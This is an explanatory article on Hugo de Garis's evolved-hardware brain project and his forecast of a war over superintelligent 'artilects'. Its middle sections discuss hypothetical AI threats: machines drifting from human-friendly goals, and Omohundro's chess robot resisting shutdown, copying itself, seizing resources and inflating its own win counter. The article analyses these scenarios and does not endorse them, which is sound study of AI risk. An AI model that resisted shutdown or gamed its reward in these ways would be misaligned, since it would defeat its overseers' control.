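# Hugo de Garis's CAM-Brain project and his forecast of an artilect war

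## Hugo de Garis and the techniques he combined

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is an Australian computer scientist who set out in 1993 to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He planned to evolve its circuits through a computer imitation of natural selection instead of designing them. He worked first at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, and then at Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels. The project's machine could hold about 75 million very simple neurons, but Starlab went bankrupt in 2001 before anyone had assembled a brain on it. During the same years, de Garis told journalists and lecture audiences that the machine's successors would far surpass human intelligence. He called such machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He wanted them built, even though he predicted that a dispute over whether to build them would end in a war killing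 billions of people.

### Life

De Garis grew up in Australia and had degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics by the age of 23. When the government conscripted him for the Vietnam War, he got a letter from an antiwar psychiatrist, failed the army medical because of it and took a boat to England. He tells this story in the long autobiographical chapter of his book manuscript *The Artilect War* (2001). He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, then spent years in industrial computing, for a Dutch electronics firm and later in Brussels, until he got bored and returned to university at 40. According to the profile *Hugo de Garis*, from his time at Starlab, he had also worked early on with the quantum theorist David Bohm.

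De Garis wrote in 1994 that he had received his doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of Brussels in January 1992, though the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University, where he once lectured, gave the year as 1991. He went to the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, on a fellowship and moved to ATR in 1993. He spent eight years in the country and disliked nearly all of it, but wrote that he stayed because Japan was paying for his machine.

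After Starlab collapsed, he taught at Utah State University until 2006, and then at Wuhan and Xiamen in China. There he won a grant of three million yuan for a second attempt, the four-year project that de Garis, Goertzel and Xiaoxi described in *The China Brain Project* (2010). He retired late in 2010, about a year before the project was due to end.

De Garis's contribution to the Japanese project was to combine four techniques that others had invented. He acknowledged that he was not an electronic engineer.

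### Artificial neurons

A brain cell, or neuron, receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, sometimes tens of thousands of them. Each synapse strengthens or weakens the signal that crosses it. If the sum of the signals exceeds the cell's threshold, the cell fires, sending pulses along its output fibre, the axon, towards other cells. An artificial neuron reproduces only the arithmetic of this process, multiplying each incoming signal by a number, the weight of that connection, and adding the results.

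Take two neurons, each connected to itself and to the other, which makes four connections. In de Garis's illustration neuron 1 is sending out a signal of 10.54 and neuron 2 a signal of 7.48. He left the weights open, so suppose that the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 has a weight of 0.5, and the connection from neuron 2 back to itself a weight of −0.25. Neuron 2 then receives

0.5 × 10.54 + (−0.25) × 7.48 = 5.27 − 1.87 = 3.40.

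If the two connections into neuron 1 have weights of −0.5 and 0.75, neuron 1 receives −5.27 + 5.61 = 0.34. With a threshold of 1 for both neurons, neuron 2 fires but neuron 1 does not. At the next step only neuron 2 sends a signal, so both sums change again. A network with loops can therefore produce an output that varies over time even when its external input is constant, which is useful for anything that has to move.

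A network's behavior depends on its weights. Changing the weight of −0.25 to 0.25, for example, raises the input to neuron 2 from 3.40 to 7.14. Making a network do a job therefore means finding the right weights. De Garis wrote each weight as eight bits (zeros and ones), so the two-neuron network fits into 32 bits. The networks in his doctoral work had 16 neurons, so they had 256 connections and needed 2,048 bits. The number of possible strings of that length has 617 digits, too many to search by trying each one.

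### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm searches such a space by breeding. John Holland of the University of Michigan first described the method in the 1960s, and *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gave a standard account. The algorithm starts with a population of random bit strings, called chromosomes, and gives each a fitness score for how well it solves the problem.

One of Mitchell's examples is a robot that must find its way to an exit. Every two bits encode one move: 10 is forward, 00 backward, 01 left and 11 right. In a simpler version with three moves and no walls, the exit is two squares forward and one to the right, and a chromosome is six bits long. The robot can end up at most six squares from the exit, so the fitness can be six minus the number of squares still to go. Four random strings might score as follows.

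| Chromosome | Moves | Squares from exit | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101001 | forward, forward, left | 2 | 4 |
| 001011 | backward, forward, right | 2 | 4 |
| 011100 | left, right, backward | 4 | 2 |
| 010000 | left, backward, backward | 6 | 0 |

The algorithm then selects parents at random, with odds that favour fitter strings. If the odds are proportional to fitness, each of the first two strings has a 40 per cent chance at every draw, the third has 20 per cent and the last has none. The draw might pair 101001 with 001011, and then 101001 with 011100.

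Crossover cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the bits after the cut. Cutting the first pair after the fourth bit gives 101011 and 001001. The first child means forward, forward, right, which takes the robot to the exit. The second leaves the robot four squares away, worse than either parent. Cutting the second pair after the second bit gives 101100 and 011001.

Mutation then flips a few bits at random. If it flips the first bit of 011001, the string becomes 111001, which leaves the robot two squares from the exit instead of four. The new population has fitnesses of 6, 2, 4 and 4, an average of 4, up from 2.5. The new strings replace the old ones and the cycle starts again.

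Real problems take many generations to solve. Mitchell gave 50 to 500 or more as typical, with results that differ from run to run because so much depends on chance. De Garis used populations of about 100 and hundreds of generations. He said in Times Higher Education that 99 per cent of mutations lower the score, but the method still works because selection discards the failures and copies the rare improvement.

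The algorithm needs only the score. De Garis argued in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996) that engineers can therefore evolve a circuit too complicated for anyone to design, or even to understand afterwards. He conceded that this "may not be good science", since the products tend to be black boxes. In practice, someone also has to reduce the task to one number that rises a little whenever a candidate gets a little better, or selection can't favor the better candidates.

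### Cellular automata

De Garis grew the networks in a cellular automaton. He compared it to an endless chessboard whose squares can take any of a fixed set of colours. At each tick of a clock, all the squares update their colours at once, following a rule that depends only on a square's own colour and those of the four squares touching it. Programmers represent the colours as numbers, called states.

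One of de Garis's rules is 1.2.2.2.5 → 5. The first five numbers are the states of the cell and its neighbours above, right, below and left, in that order. Under this rule, a cell in state 1 becomes a 5 if it has a 5 on its left and 2s on its other three sides. Here is a small piece of grid before and after one tick.

```
before         after
2 2 2 2        2 2 2 2
1 5 1 2        1 1 5 2
2 2 2 2        2 2 2 2
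```

The rule applies only to the third cell in the middle row. A second rule, such as 5.2.1.2.1 → 1, has to turn the old 5 back into a 1, or the 5s would accumulate along the row. Because both changes happen at the same tick, a 5 seems to travel one square to the right, although no cell has moved.

The row of 1s in its casing of 2s is a wire, and the 5 is a signal running along it. De Garis wrote further rules by hand that made a wire grow longer, turn or fork when certain signals reached its end. A sequence of these signals could therefore grow a tangle of wires from a short stub, and the wires could serve as the fibres of a neural network. He left the rules fixed and used the sequence of signals as the chromosome.

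Cellular automata also suited the hardware of the time. The state of a cell fit in one byte of memory, so a workstation with a gigabyte could store a billion cells. Since each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours, a machine with enough circuitry can update many at once. An ordinary computer has to update them more or less one by one, so de Garis's simulations were very slow.

### Reprogrammable chips

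De Garis learned of a way to speed up his slow evolution runs in the summer of 1992, when he asked an electronic engineer he knew at George Mason University, in Virginia, for advice. After about an hour of conversation, the engineer mentioned field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which de Garis had never heard of.

Unlike an ordinary chip, whose circuit is fixed in the factory, an FPGA can be given a new circuit after it is made. It contains a grid of small logic cells and a memory whose bits determine what each cell computes and which neighbouring cells supply its inputs. Loading a different string of bits into that memory changes the circuit. De Garis wanted to know whether this could be done an unlimited number of times, and the engineer told him it could if the chip used ordinary rewritable memory.

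A much simplified, imaginary chip shows why this excited him. Each of its cells has two inputs and two configuration bits. With the bits 00, a cell outputs a 1 only if both inputs are 1, and with 01, it does so if at least one input is 1. With 10, it outputs a 1 if exactly one input is 1, and with 11, it does so unless both are. Six bits configure three such cells. The string 101011, which took the robot to its exit, would set the first two cells to 10 and the third to 11, and a mutation in the last bit would make all three alike. The configuration string can therefore be the chromosome, and selection, crossover and mutation work exactly as before. To score a string, the experimenter loads it into the chip, feeds in test signals and measures the output. De Garis called this evolvable hardware and has described himself as the father of the field.

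Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, however, was the first person to evolve an FPGA configuration directly on a real chip. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a Xilinx chip. Each cell had 18 configuration bits, so the chromosome was 1,800 bits long. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock. He began with 50 random strings, none of which showed any ability to do this. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit was switching cleanly between two steady voltages, one for each tone.

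Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the result. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson froze them, probably because they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Two details of the experiment are relevant to de Garis's plans. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a cut-off, so small improvements did not raise it. The experiment also showed that evolution in hardware is fast only when the scoring is fast, since its speed depended far more on the test than on the chip. Each candidate was tested on five seconds of tones, and at that rate testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations would take about two weeks.

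De Garis's own machine, the CAM-Brain Machine, used a chip from the same Xilinx family, as de Garis, de Penning and colleagues reported in *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (2001). The machine combined all four techniques. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, describes how the FPGAs carry out a genetic algorithm that evolves neural networks made of the cells of a cellular automaton.

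### Main events, 1989 to 2002

- 1989: De Garis begins to evolve neural networks in Brussels and first warns of artilects.
- January 1992: He receives his doctorate. Soon afterwards he moves to Japan.
- Summer 1992: He conceives the idea of evolving circuits inside FPGAs.
- 1993: He joins ATR and starts to announce a brain of a billion neurons by 2001.
- Summer 1994: He completes a two-dimensional simulation of his growing networks.
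- 1996: Felix Gers, a student working with him, devises CoDi, a neural model simple enough to fit on chips.
- 1997: ATR contracts the American firm Genobyte to design the CAM-Brain Machine.
- Early 1999: ATR receives the first machine, which still has faults.
- February 2000: De Garis moves to Starlab.
- Mid-2000: Evolution experiments begin in earnest on the debugged hardware.
- February 2001: ATR closes the laboratory where the project began.
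- 2001: Starlab goes bankrupt, and de Garis moves to Utah State University.
- 2002: De Garis and Korkin publish *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, the last research paper of the project.

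## The first warning about artilects, 1989 to 1990

De Garis warned about artilects four years before he had a project to build a brain. In May 1989 he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay for the journal *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*. He predicted that within one to two generations engineers could build brain-like computers with millions or even billions of artificial neurons. He expected the main political question of the 21st century would then be whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species.

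A companion article, *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), reached readers first, in the June issue of AI Magazine. In it, de Garis expected computers to have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within one generation, and researchers to know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He asked for a world conference on what he called the artilect debate. His six pages came first among the articles in the issue, *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989), which was otherwise about much less ambitious machines. It also had a paper on how far expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) could go and a column on a prize for the chess computer Deep Thought.

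According to World Wide Words, a website about English vocabulary, de Garis apparently coined the words "artilect" and "intelligist", his name for an AI researcher. Some people later used "artilect" in a much weaker sense than his, for any device that learns by itself.

De Garis introduced the danger by comparing AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. When physicists announced that they had split the uranium atom, very few of their colleagues thought hard about the consequences, and humanity ended up with the possibility of a war that would kill billions. He feared that AI researchers were about to make the same mistake with connectionism, the attempt to build intelligence out of networks of artificial neurons, and wanted them to consider the consequences while the machines were still decades away. He also recognized that an artilect could itself decide to turn against people,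 whereas a bomb is "totally stupid" and the danger lies in what the people controlling it decide to do.

De Garis wrote that disquiet was growing among intelligists around the world. His evidence was thin, since he cited only a paper by David Waltz of the Thinking Machines Corporation and his own article in AI Magazine.

### From self-redesign to changed morals

De Garis began with the physical advantages of machines over brains. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres per second, but signals between electronic components travel at close to the speed of light, about a million times as fast. Genes also fix the architecture of a brain, which he said had a trillion neurons (more than ten times the current estimate). A machine could keep adding components with no obvious limit.

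De Garis also imagined that artilects could redesign themselves by carrying out "Darwinian experiments" on themselves or on parts of themselves and keeping the changes that succeeded. A smarter machine would be better and faster at redesign, so the process might become exponential. Beyond a take-off point, humans would seem to artilects as mice seem to humans. He did not consider that improvements might get harder to find as the easy ones ran out, which could slow even a much smarter machine.

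De Garis next considered how such a machine could tell whether a change was an improvement. Some parts of a machine evaluate others. A program that plans routes, for example, needs some way to score them. De Garis reasoned that this hierarchy has to end somewhere, because any machine is a finite physical object. At the top are what he called "givens", structures that govern how the machine functions and that no higher structure evaluates. The givens can serve as the standard while the machine changes only its lower levels, but de Garis could not see what standard would remain if it changed the givens themselves.

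Living things have the same problem, and in biology, he wrote, the standard is survival. Artilects might have no other standard. But survival is only a test if some individuals die, and an artilect might never die. If an artilect produces a modified offspring and decides that the experiment has failed, the offspring, which is also autonomous, may not let its parent terminate it. If the failures live on, every experiment adds another immortal being that consumes scarce resources. The artilects could limit their experiments and stagnate, replace older versions with newer ones, or migrate into space to find more resources.

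De Garis thought that humans would be powerless to intervene. The changes would be random, and people would not be intelligent enough to predict how they would affect an artilect's brain. A change might therefore reach the "moral circuits" and remove any sympathy the machine had for humans. If materials on Earth then ran short, artilects might decide to get rid of the inferior species that used the most. De Garis did not think this would require any special malice, arguing that human morality is itself a result of biological evolution and that people have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle.

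De Garis rejected Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's fiction, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and must protect itself where the first two laws allow. De Garis considered such laws unsuitable for a machine that makes random changes to itself, because humans could never be sure that it would stay favourable to them. In *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, Peter Turney, a machine-learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council, described a separate weakness that affects even machines that never change their own programs. To obey the first law, a machine has to decide what a human being is, and it might decide that it is one itself or that most people are not.

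Turney also suspected that superintelligence was incompatible with subservience, but he left the question to further research. De Garis settled it by definition. He accepted that people would build intelligent, totally obedient machines, but said that these were not artilects, so artilects are trivially beyond human control. The definition doesn't establish whether a sufficiently intelligent machine has to be an artilect, which is the important question for anyone deciding whether to build one.

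### A ban, two factions and a distant planet

De Garis expected the decision to come between 2009 and 2039, 20 to 50 years after he wrote. He doubted that a world state able to enforce a ban would exist by then. Without one, military powers would say that they had to continue in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers. Continuing would give either side an advantage if its rival stopped and reduce its risk of defeat if its rival did not. Both might therefore continue until it was too late, even if they would prefer a joint halt.

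He therefore called for a "skeleton" world government within a generation. He thought global telecommunications and the growth of a world language made this less naive than it sounded. But he did not explain why better communication would persuade rival armies to give up a decisive weapon, or how a skeleton government would stop a state that refused.

De Garis asked whether a ban, if one came about, should last forever. One could argue that humanity has a moral duty to start the next major phase of evolution, and that failing to do so would be a crime on a cosmic scale. He set out this moral case much more fully in 2001. He called the people who would let artilects evolve freely Cosmists, because he expected highly evolved artilects to leave this "provincial little planet" for the stars. He called their opponents Terras, or Terrestrialists, because they wanted humans to stay dominant on Earth.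 Both labels come from this essay, although he later changed "Terras" to "Terrans".

De Garis compared the two camps to capitalists and communists, a natural comparison in May 1989, and foresaw a bitter conflict on a "planetary and military scale". He gave no death toll for it. The billions of deaths in the essay refer to a nuclear war, and he didn't work out how the artilect dispute could kill as many people until later writings.

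De Garis's picture of the artilects' future is not quite consistent. They would have much less reason to fight humans over materials on Earth if they left for the stars, and if they stayed and competed, the Cosmists would be wrong about what they are creating. Both outcomes are possible, but de Garis did not say which he thought was more likely, and readers would need to know that to choose a side.

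He suggested a way to avoid the conflict. Spacecraft in the 21st century might be able to carry whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences. But he acknowledged that the artilects might choose to come back, and that they would be intelligent enough to overcome any defences the Terras had prepared. A more immediate difficulty is that the plan removes only the Cosmists who agree to go. The Terras would still have to enforce a ban on Earth against everyone else, including the military powers that de Garis expected to defeat such a ban.

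### What Good had already written

Much of the technical part of de Garis's warning dated back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. De Garis used the phrase "ultra intelligent machine" in his subtitle, though his reference list does not include Good. Like de Garis, Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles those later machines would use.

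But Good drew the opposite practical conclusion, that human survival depended on building the machine early. It would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

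Good had already mentioned the worst consequence in a 1959 IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, and wrote that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Others had suggested both runaway self-improvement and human extinction before de Garis. He added an argument that an aim like Good's would not last, however carefully people set it. He also raised the political question of who would want the machines built and who would fight to prevent it, whereas Good had written about the survival of "man" as though everyone would want the same thing.

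### Would a capable machine let its goals drift?

Good's remedy is useless if the machine's aim drifts, so its value depends on whether a machine would change its own top-level goals at random. Darwinian methods do not require this. In the genetic algorithm that guided a robot to an exit, mutation changed the robot's moves but never the rule that scored them. A machine could likewise try millions of random designs for its own circuits and keep the same aim, as long as the scoring rule defined that aim and did not mutate. De Garis needed the stronger assumption that the scoring rule would mutate too.

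The American AI researcher Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any advanced system would try to prevent that. He gave a short version of the argument in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis, and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). By an intelligent system he meant one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Changing its own software is particularly important because the change affects everything the system does afterwards. A better algorithm brings a permanent benefit, but a change that subtly alters the system's goal may make it work against its present goal from then on. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything, and to protect its utility function, which ranks possible outcomes by how desirable they are.

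One of Omohundro's examples is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. In an illustration with invented numbers, the agent expects to collect 1,000 books if it leaves itself alone, 2,000 if it doubles its speed and keeps its goal, and none if it triples its speed but becomes a book burner. It has to choose while it still loves books, so it doubles its speed and rejects the other modification.

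This answers de Garis's question about the givens. The machine can use its current top-level goal to judge a new one, by predicting what it would do under the new goal and scoring the result, so it doesn't need a higher level. Almost any replacement will score worse than the original.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding every moment when the stored function has the value zero. It might take up so much memory that the system deletes parts it never expects to use. Or the system might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show the change to an opponent, to make its threat to retaliate credible. He dismissed the first two as unlikely but found the third more interesting. It also fits de Garis's scenario well, since a machine in a conflict between armed factions would have opponents to deter.

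A system may also fail to keep a goal it wants to keep. Suppose the change that doubles the agent's speed has some chance, *p*, of corrupting its goal and leaving no books. The expected number of books is then 2,000 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 1,000 whenever *p* is below one half. If it has no safer option, an agent that cares only about the expected number of books will accept almost even odds of losing its goal. Small risks also add up. If each change has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of surviving 100 changes.

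Careful checking would reduce these risks, and Omohundro expected machines to check carefully. But de Garis had argued that humans can't foresee the effects of changes to an artilect because doing so takes a greater intellect than theirs. An artilect that designs a successor more intelligent than itself may have the same problem. Competition would increase the risk, since a military power that tests every change for months may lose to one that doesn't. Drift is still much less likely than de Garis assumed for a machine that has explicit goals and can predict the effects of changing them, but it could happen by accident.

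The machine would not be safe even if it preserved its goals perfectly. Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist attempts to turn it off, because it can't play while it is off. It will try to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, because both lead to more chess. Its designers left out everything else they cared about, and the robot now has a reason to stop them from adding it. The exact wording of the goal also matters. If the designers tell the robot to maximize the number in the register that counts its wins, it can increase the number directly without ever playing.

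The danger therefore lies in the goals the machine starts with rather than in later changes to them, and this affects de Garis's politics. If every moral code eventually drifts, nobody can build a safe artilect, and the only question left is whether to build one at all, which divides people neatly into Cosmists and Terras. If goals tend to last, people can also take a third position, that such machines are acceptable once their designers know how to give them the right goals and can check that they have done so. Good had already pointed in this direction in 1959, and Omohundro ended his talk with the hope of combining artificial intelligence with human values. De Garis kept his two camps, and in a paper on the website of the same conference series he again predicted that humanity would be bitterly divided over whether to build artilects. He now expected them to have trillions of trillions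 of times human mental capacity.

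## From evolved walking to the billion-neuron plan, 1989 to 1996

De Garis began evolving neural networks in 1989, the year he first warned about artilects. The networks he evolved for his doctorate never had more than 16 neurons. A few people had already used genetic algorithms to find the weights of neural networks, but only for tasks in which the output stayed constant. De Garis saw no need for that limit and tried to evolve a network that could make a pair of stick legs walk, which requires constantly changing signals.

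Each chromosome set the network's weights to values between −1 and +1. The program built the network, gave it some starting signals and used the outputs of certain neurons as the angles of the four lines that made up the legs. The fitness was the distance the legs covered in a given time. This worked, though de Garis recalled in 2001 that it took "a few tricks". He believed he was the first to evolve the changing behaviour of a neural network. He may well have been right, since he presented the legs at a conference in August 1990, and Randall Beer and John Gallagher of Case Western Reserve University in Ohio reported similar work in 1991.

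### Lizzy

De Garis then moved on to Lizzy, a four-legged creature simulated in three dimensions. He evolved a separate network, or module, for each of five behaviours: walking straight, turning left, turning right, pecking at food and mating. To make Lizzy turn, the program switched off the inputs to the walking module and fed that module's outputs into the turning module. The legs went smoothly from walking to turning.

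Lizzy also needed a way to switch between behaviours. De Garis evolved detector modules that responded to a signal's strength, its frequency or the difference in strength between two signals. Decision modules connected the detectors to the behaviours. A decision module might trigger an action when one signal was above a set threshold and a second signal was below a different threshold. With all three kinds of module, Lizzy could detect prey, mates and predators, and approach or flee.

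De Garis wrote in 1996 that virtually every network he tried to evolve had succeeded, and this convinced him that he could build much larger nervous systems the same way. But each network had a narrow job that he had chosen and knew how to score. Lizzy gave him little evidence about how well the method would work for jobs harder to define, or for hundreds of modules that have to work together.

The immediate problem was speed. A fully connected network of 16 neurons needs 256 multiplications at every time step, and de Garis's Macintosh did them more or less one after another. With a dozen such modules, which need about 3,000 multiplications per step, Lizzy slowed visibly on the screen. De Garis wanted to give a robot kitten a thousand behaviours, which would take more than 250,000 multiplications per step if all the modules ran at once. Evolving the modules takes far longer than running them,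 because the computer has to test every candidate in every generation.

### Who started evolvable hardware?

De Garis had been imagining "Darwin Machines", hardware that evolves its own structure, for a few years before his conversation about FPGAs in the summer of 1992. The chips gave him a way to build one. He presented the idea in a seminar when he got back to Japan and promoted it in papers and at conferences. In 1993 he thought such machines were only a year or two away.

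De Garis's later claim to be the father of evolvable hardware spread through the press. Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* described the field as an idea he had in 1992, and his unfinished machine as its expected first significant example. Other researchers have strong claims too. Tetsuya Higuchi led a group at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, where de Garis spent 1992 on his fellowship. That year Higuchi wrote a conference paper on evolving hardware with five colleagues, including de Garis as fifth author. Its subtitle described the work as a first step towards a Darwin Machine, which was de Garis's phrase. He evidently influenced Higuchi's group, but he was not working alone. The Swiss engineer Daniel Mange also started in the field, independently of Higuchi.

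In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995), Thompson credited de Garis with the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" evolution. In extrinsic evolution, a computer simulates each candidate circuit and only the winner goes onto a chip, while in intrinsic evolution every candidate runs on the real chip. Thompson also reported in the paper the first evolution of a real hardware controller for a real robot.

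The tone discriminator Thompson evolved in 1996 showed that intrinsic evolution could work on an FPGA. Each cell of the chip passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, yet the circuit distinguished waves lasting a thousandth of a second from waves lasting a ten-thousandth. De Garis has a good claim to be one of the founders of evolvable hardware and its most energetic publicist. "Father" is too strong, because he shared the early work with Higuchi and had not evolved a circuit on a chip when Thompson did.

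The two men also wanted different things from the hardware. Thompson let evolution exploit any physical quirk of the silicon. He warned that a circuit evolved this way might fail on a second chip of the same type, since no two chips are exactly alike. That would have been a serious problem for de Garis, who wanted to evolve thousands of modules and then move them into a brain. A cellular automaton avoids the problem because the same rules give the same result on any working machine. However, evolution can then use only what the rules allow, and the hardware is just a fast way to run a simulation.

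De Garis and Thompson also disagreed about testing. De Garis had suggested simulating an environment in electronics next to the evolving circuit, so that a robot controller could run its trials at high speed. Thompson replied that it is extremely hard to simulate a robot's surroundings well enough for the controller to work in reality, especially if the robot can see. A controller evolved in a speeded-up world would also have to be slowed down by the same factor before it could be used.

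### A billion cells and a billion neurons

De Garis moved to ATR in 1993 on a contract of seven or eight years and announced a plan to reach a billion neurons by 2001. Most researchers were working with tens or hundreds, and he remembered people laughing at him. He still wanted to evolve brains directly in hardware but thought the techniques were too immature, so as a compromise he decided to grow the networks in a cellular automaton held in ordinary computer memory.

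De Garis based his goal of a billion neurons on the billion cells that a workstation could store. In his 2001 account he wrote that billions of cells had seemed "more than enough for a billion neurons". This is true only if a neuron takes up no more than a few cells. In his model each one took tens of thousands, because a neuron needs space for its branches as well as its body.

In 1994 de Garis published an estimate that a module of about 15 connected neurons would fit in a cube of 100 cells on a side, or a million cells. By the 1996 report he had raised this to 40 neurons, or 25,000 cells for each. The table shows how many neurons different amounts of memory could hold on these estimates.

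| Memory at one byte per cell | Cells | Neurons, 1994 estimate | Neurons, 1996 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 1 billion | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 1 trillion | 15 million | 40 million |
| 25,000 gigabytes | 25 trillion | 375 million | 1 billion |

The gigabyte workstation was therefore too small by a factor of 25,000, even on the more generous estimate. One byte per cell was also too little, because a byte can distinguish only 256 states and the model used about 500. Storing each cell in two bytes would double the memory needed.

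De Garis was inconsistent about the target. The title of the 1994 paper gave the goal as a million modules in a trillion cells. At 15 neurons per module, that is 15 million neurons, less than 2 per cent of a billion. The 1996 report included an estimate of 25 trillion cells for a billion neurons, but according to its summary, one trillion cells could hold "billions".

In *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*, de Garis (1995) thought it might be feasible to evolve a thousand neurons within a year or so and a million within five years. That left about a year to get from a million to a billion by the 2001 deadline. For that last thousandfold increase, he relied on nanoscale electronics, which were not yet a usable technology.

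### How the networks grew

De Garis started with a flat version, whose wires, or trails, were three cells wide including their casing. The chromosome contained six kinds of growth signal, which made a trail extend, turn left, turn right, fork left or right while continuing ahead, or split into a T. After a few hundred clock ticks, the space filled up and growth stopped. The program then cleared away the growth signals and used the trails to carry neural signals.

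There were three kinds of trail. Dendrites carried signals towards a neuron, and excitatory and inhibitory axons carried them away. If an axon and a dendrite collided, they formed a synapse. An excitatory axon passed its signal on unchanged, while an inhibitory one reversed its sign. Signals had values between −240 and +240.

The effective weight of a connection depended on the distance along the dendrite from the synapse to the neuron, and the model did not store it separately. A signal kept its full strength along the axon, but after crossing the synapse it lost a fixed amount with each cell of the dendrite. If it lost 2 units per cell (an invented figure), a signal of 200 would reach the neuron as 140 after 30 cells, or as 80 after 60. A change in the growth sequence that moved the synapse would therefore change the weight.

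Writing the rules was miserable work, because trails could collide in so many ways that de Garis feared he would spend years covering them all. He limited the possibilities by making the trails grow in step with one another on a grid with a spacing of six cells. Neural signals then also arrived at junctions at the same time, so he didn't need rules for signals that arrived slightly apart. The two-dimensional version still took more than 11,000 handwritten rules, and he finished it in the summer of 1994.

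De Garis tested it on four tasks, each with its own fitness measure. He first evolved networks to have as many synapses as possible, and the number rose steadily. Next he evolved a network whose output settled at a value he had chosen, and this worked perfectly. He also evolved an oscillator with a chosen frequency and amplitude, but this took a full day on a Sun workstation. The last task was a primitive retina. A line moved across a grid of 16 detector neurons, and the network had to report the line's speed and direction. This network also evolved, but even more slowly than the oscillator.

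These results showed that the growth sequences could evolve into working circuits, which had been far from obvious. The tasks were about as difficult as those he had set Lizzy's modules a few years earlier. De Garis did not take the flat version very seriously. Trails in a plane can't cross without colliding, so neighbouring neurons soon block each other's growth, and modules can't easily send long axons to each other.

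### MIT's CAM-8

Late in 1994 ATR received a CAM-8, a machine built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for running cellular automata. It cost about $40,000, fitted on de Garis's desk and updated 200 million cells a second by looking up each new state in a table instead of calculating it. De Garis estimated that evolving a flat network of four neurons, with ten chromosomes over 100 generations, would take 4.6 days on a workstation but 50 seconds on the CAM-8.

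He extended the same sum to a billion neurons. "CAM2001" was his name for a machine with the electronics he expected in 2001.

| Neurons | Machines | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 workstation | 4.6 days |
| 4 | 1 CAM-8 | 50 seconds |
| 40 | 10 CAM-8s | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 CAM-8s | 3.5 hours |
| 1 million | 10 CAM-8s | 5 months |
| 1 million | 10 CAM2001s | 13.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 100 CAM2001s | 2 months |

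For the CAM2001, de Garis assumed that the speed and density of electronics would each double every two years for eight years, improving performance by a factor of 16 × 16 = 256. But he was writing in December 1995, so 2001 was at most six years away. Six years give a factor of 8 × 8 = 64, which raises the last estimate from two months to eight. This is a fairly small error for such a speculative forecast. De Garis also quoted a much bolder prediction from two of the MIT researchers, that a machine able to update a trillion cells every tenth of a nanosecond would be feasible by about 2000. Such a machine would have been some 200 billion times as fast as the CAM2001.

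A more important assumption is that the search gets no harder as the network grows. Every row of the table has ten chromosomes and 100 generations, or 1,000 trials, whether the network has four neurons or a billion. A larger network needs a longer growth sequence, which has vastly more possible variants, and there is no reason to expect 1,000 trials to find a good one. It is also unclear what the score would measure. De Garis saw this difficulty and asked what one would want to do with a billion evolved neurons, or even a thousand.

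To keep the search from growing out of control, de Garis proposed evolving small modules separately and then connecting them. A billion neurons would require 25 million modules of 40 neurons each. He hoped that another machine, under development at the Japanese telephone company NTT, would evolve a module in about a minute. At that rate, one machine would need about 48 years to evolve them all, while 100 machines could finish in about six months.

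Staffing would have limited the project more than hardware, because people had to decide what each module should do and how to score it. In his 1997 seminar abstract *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis still expected the billion neurons on time and reported that his group had already created circuits with 10 million. He also proposed that Japan employ 2,000 "evolutionary engineers" from 2000 to 2005 to build a brain of 10 million modules, or a billion neurons at about 100 per module. Each engineer would have had to complete 1,000 modules a year, about four every working day, and the work would have ended four years after his deadline for the billion neurons.

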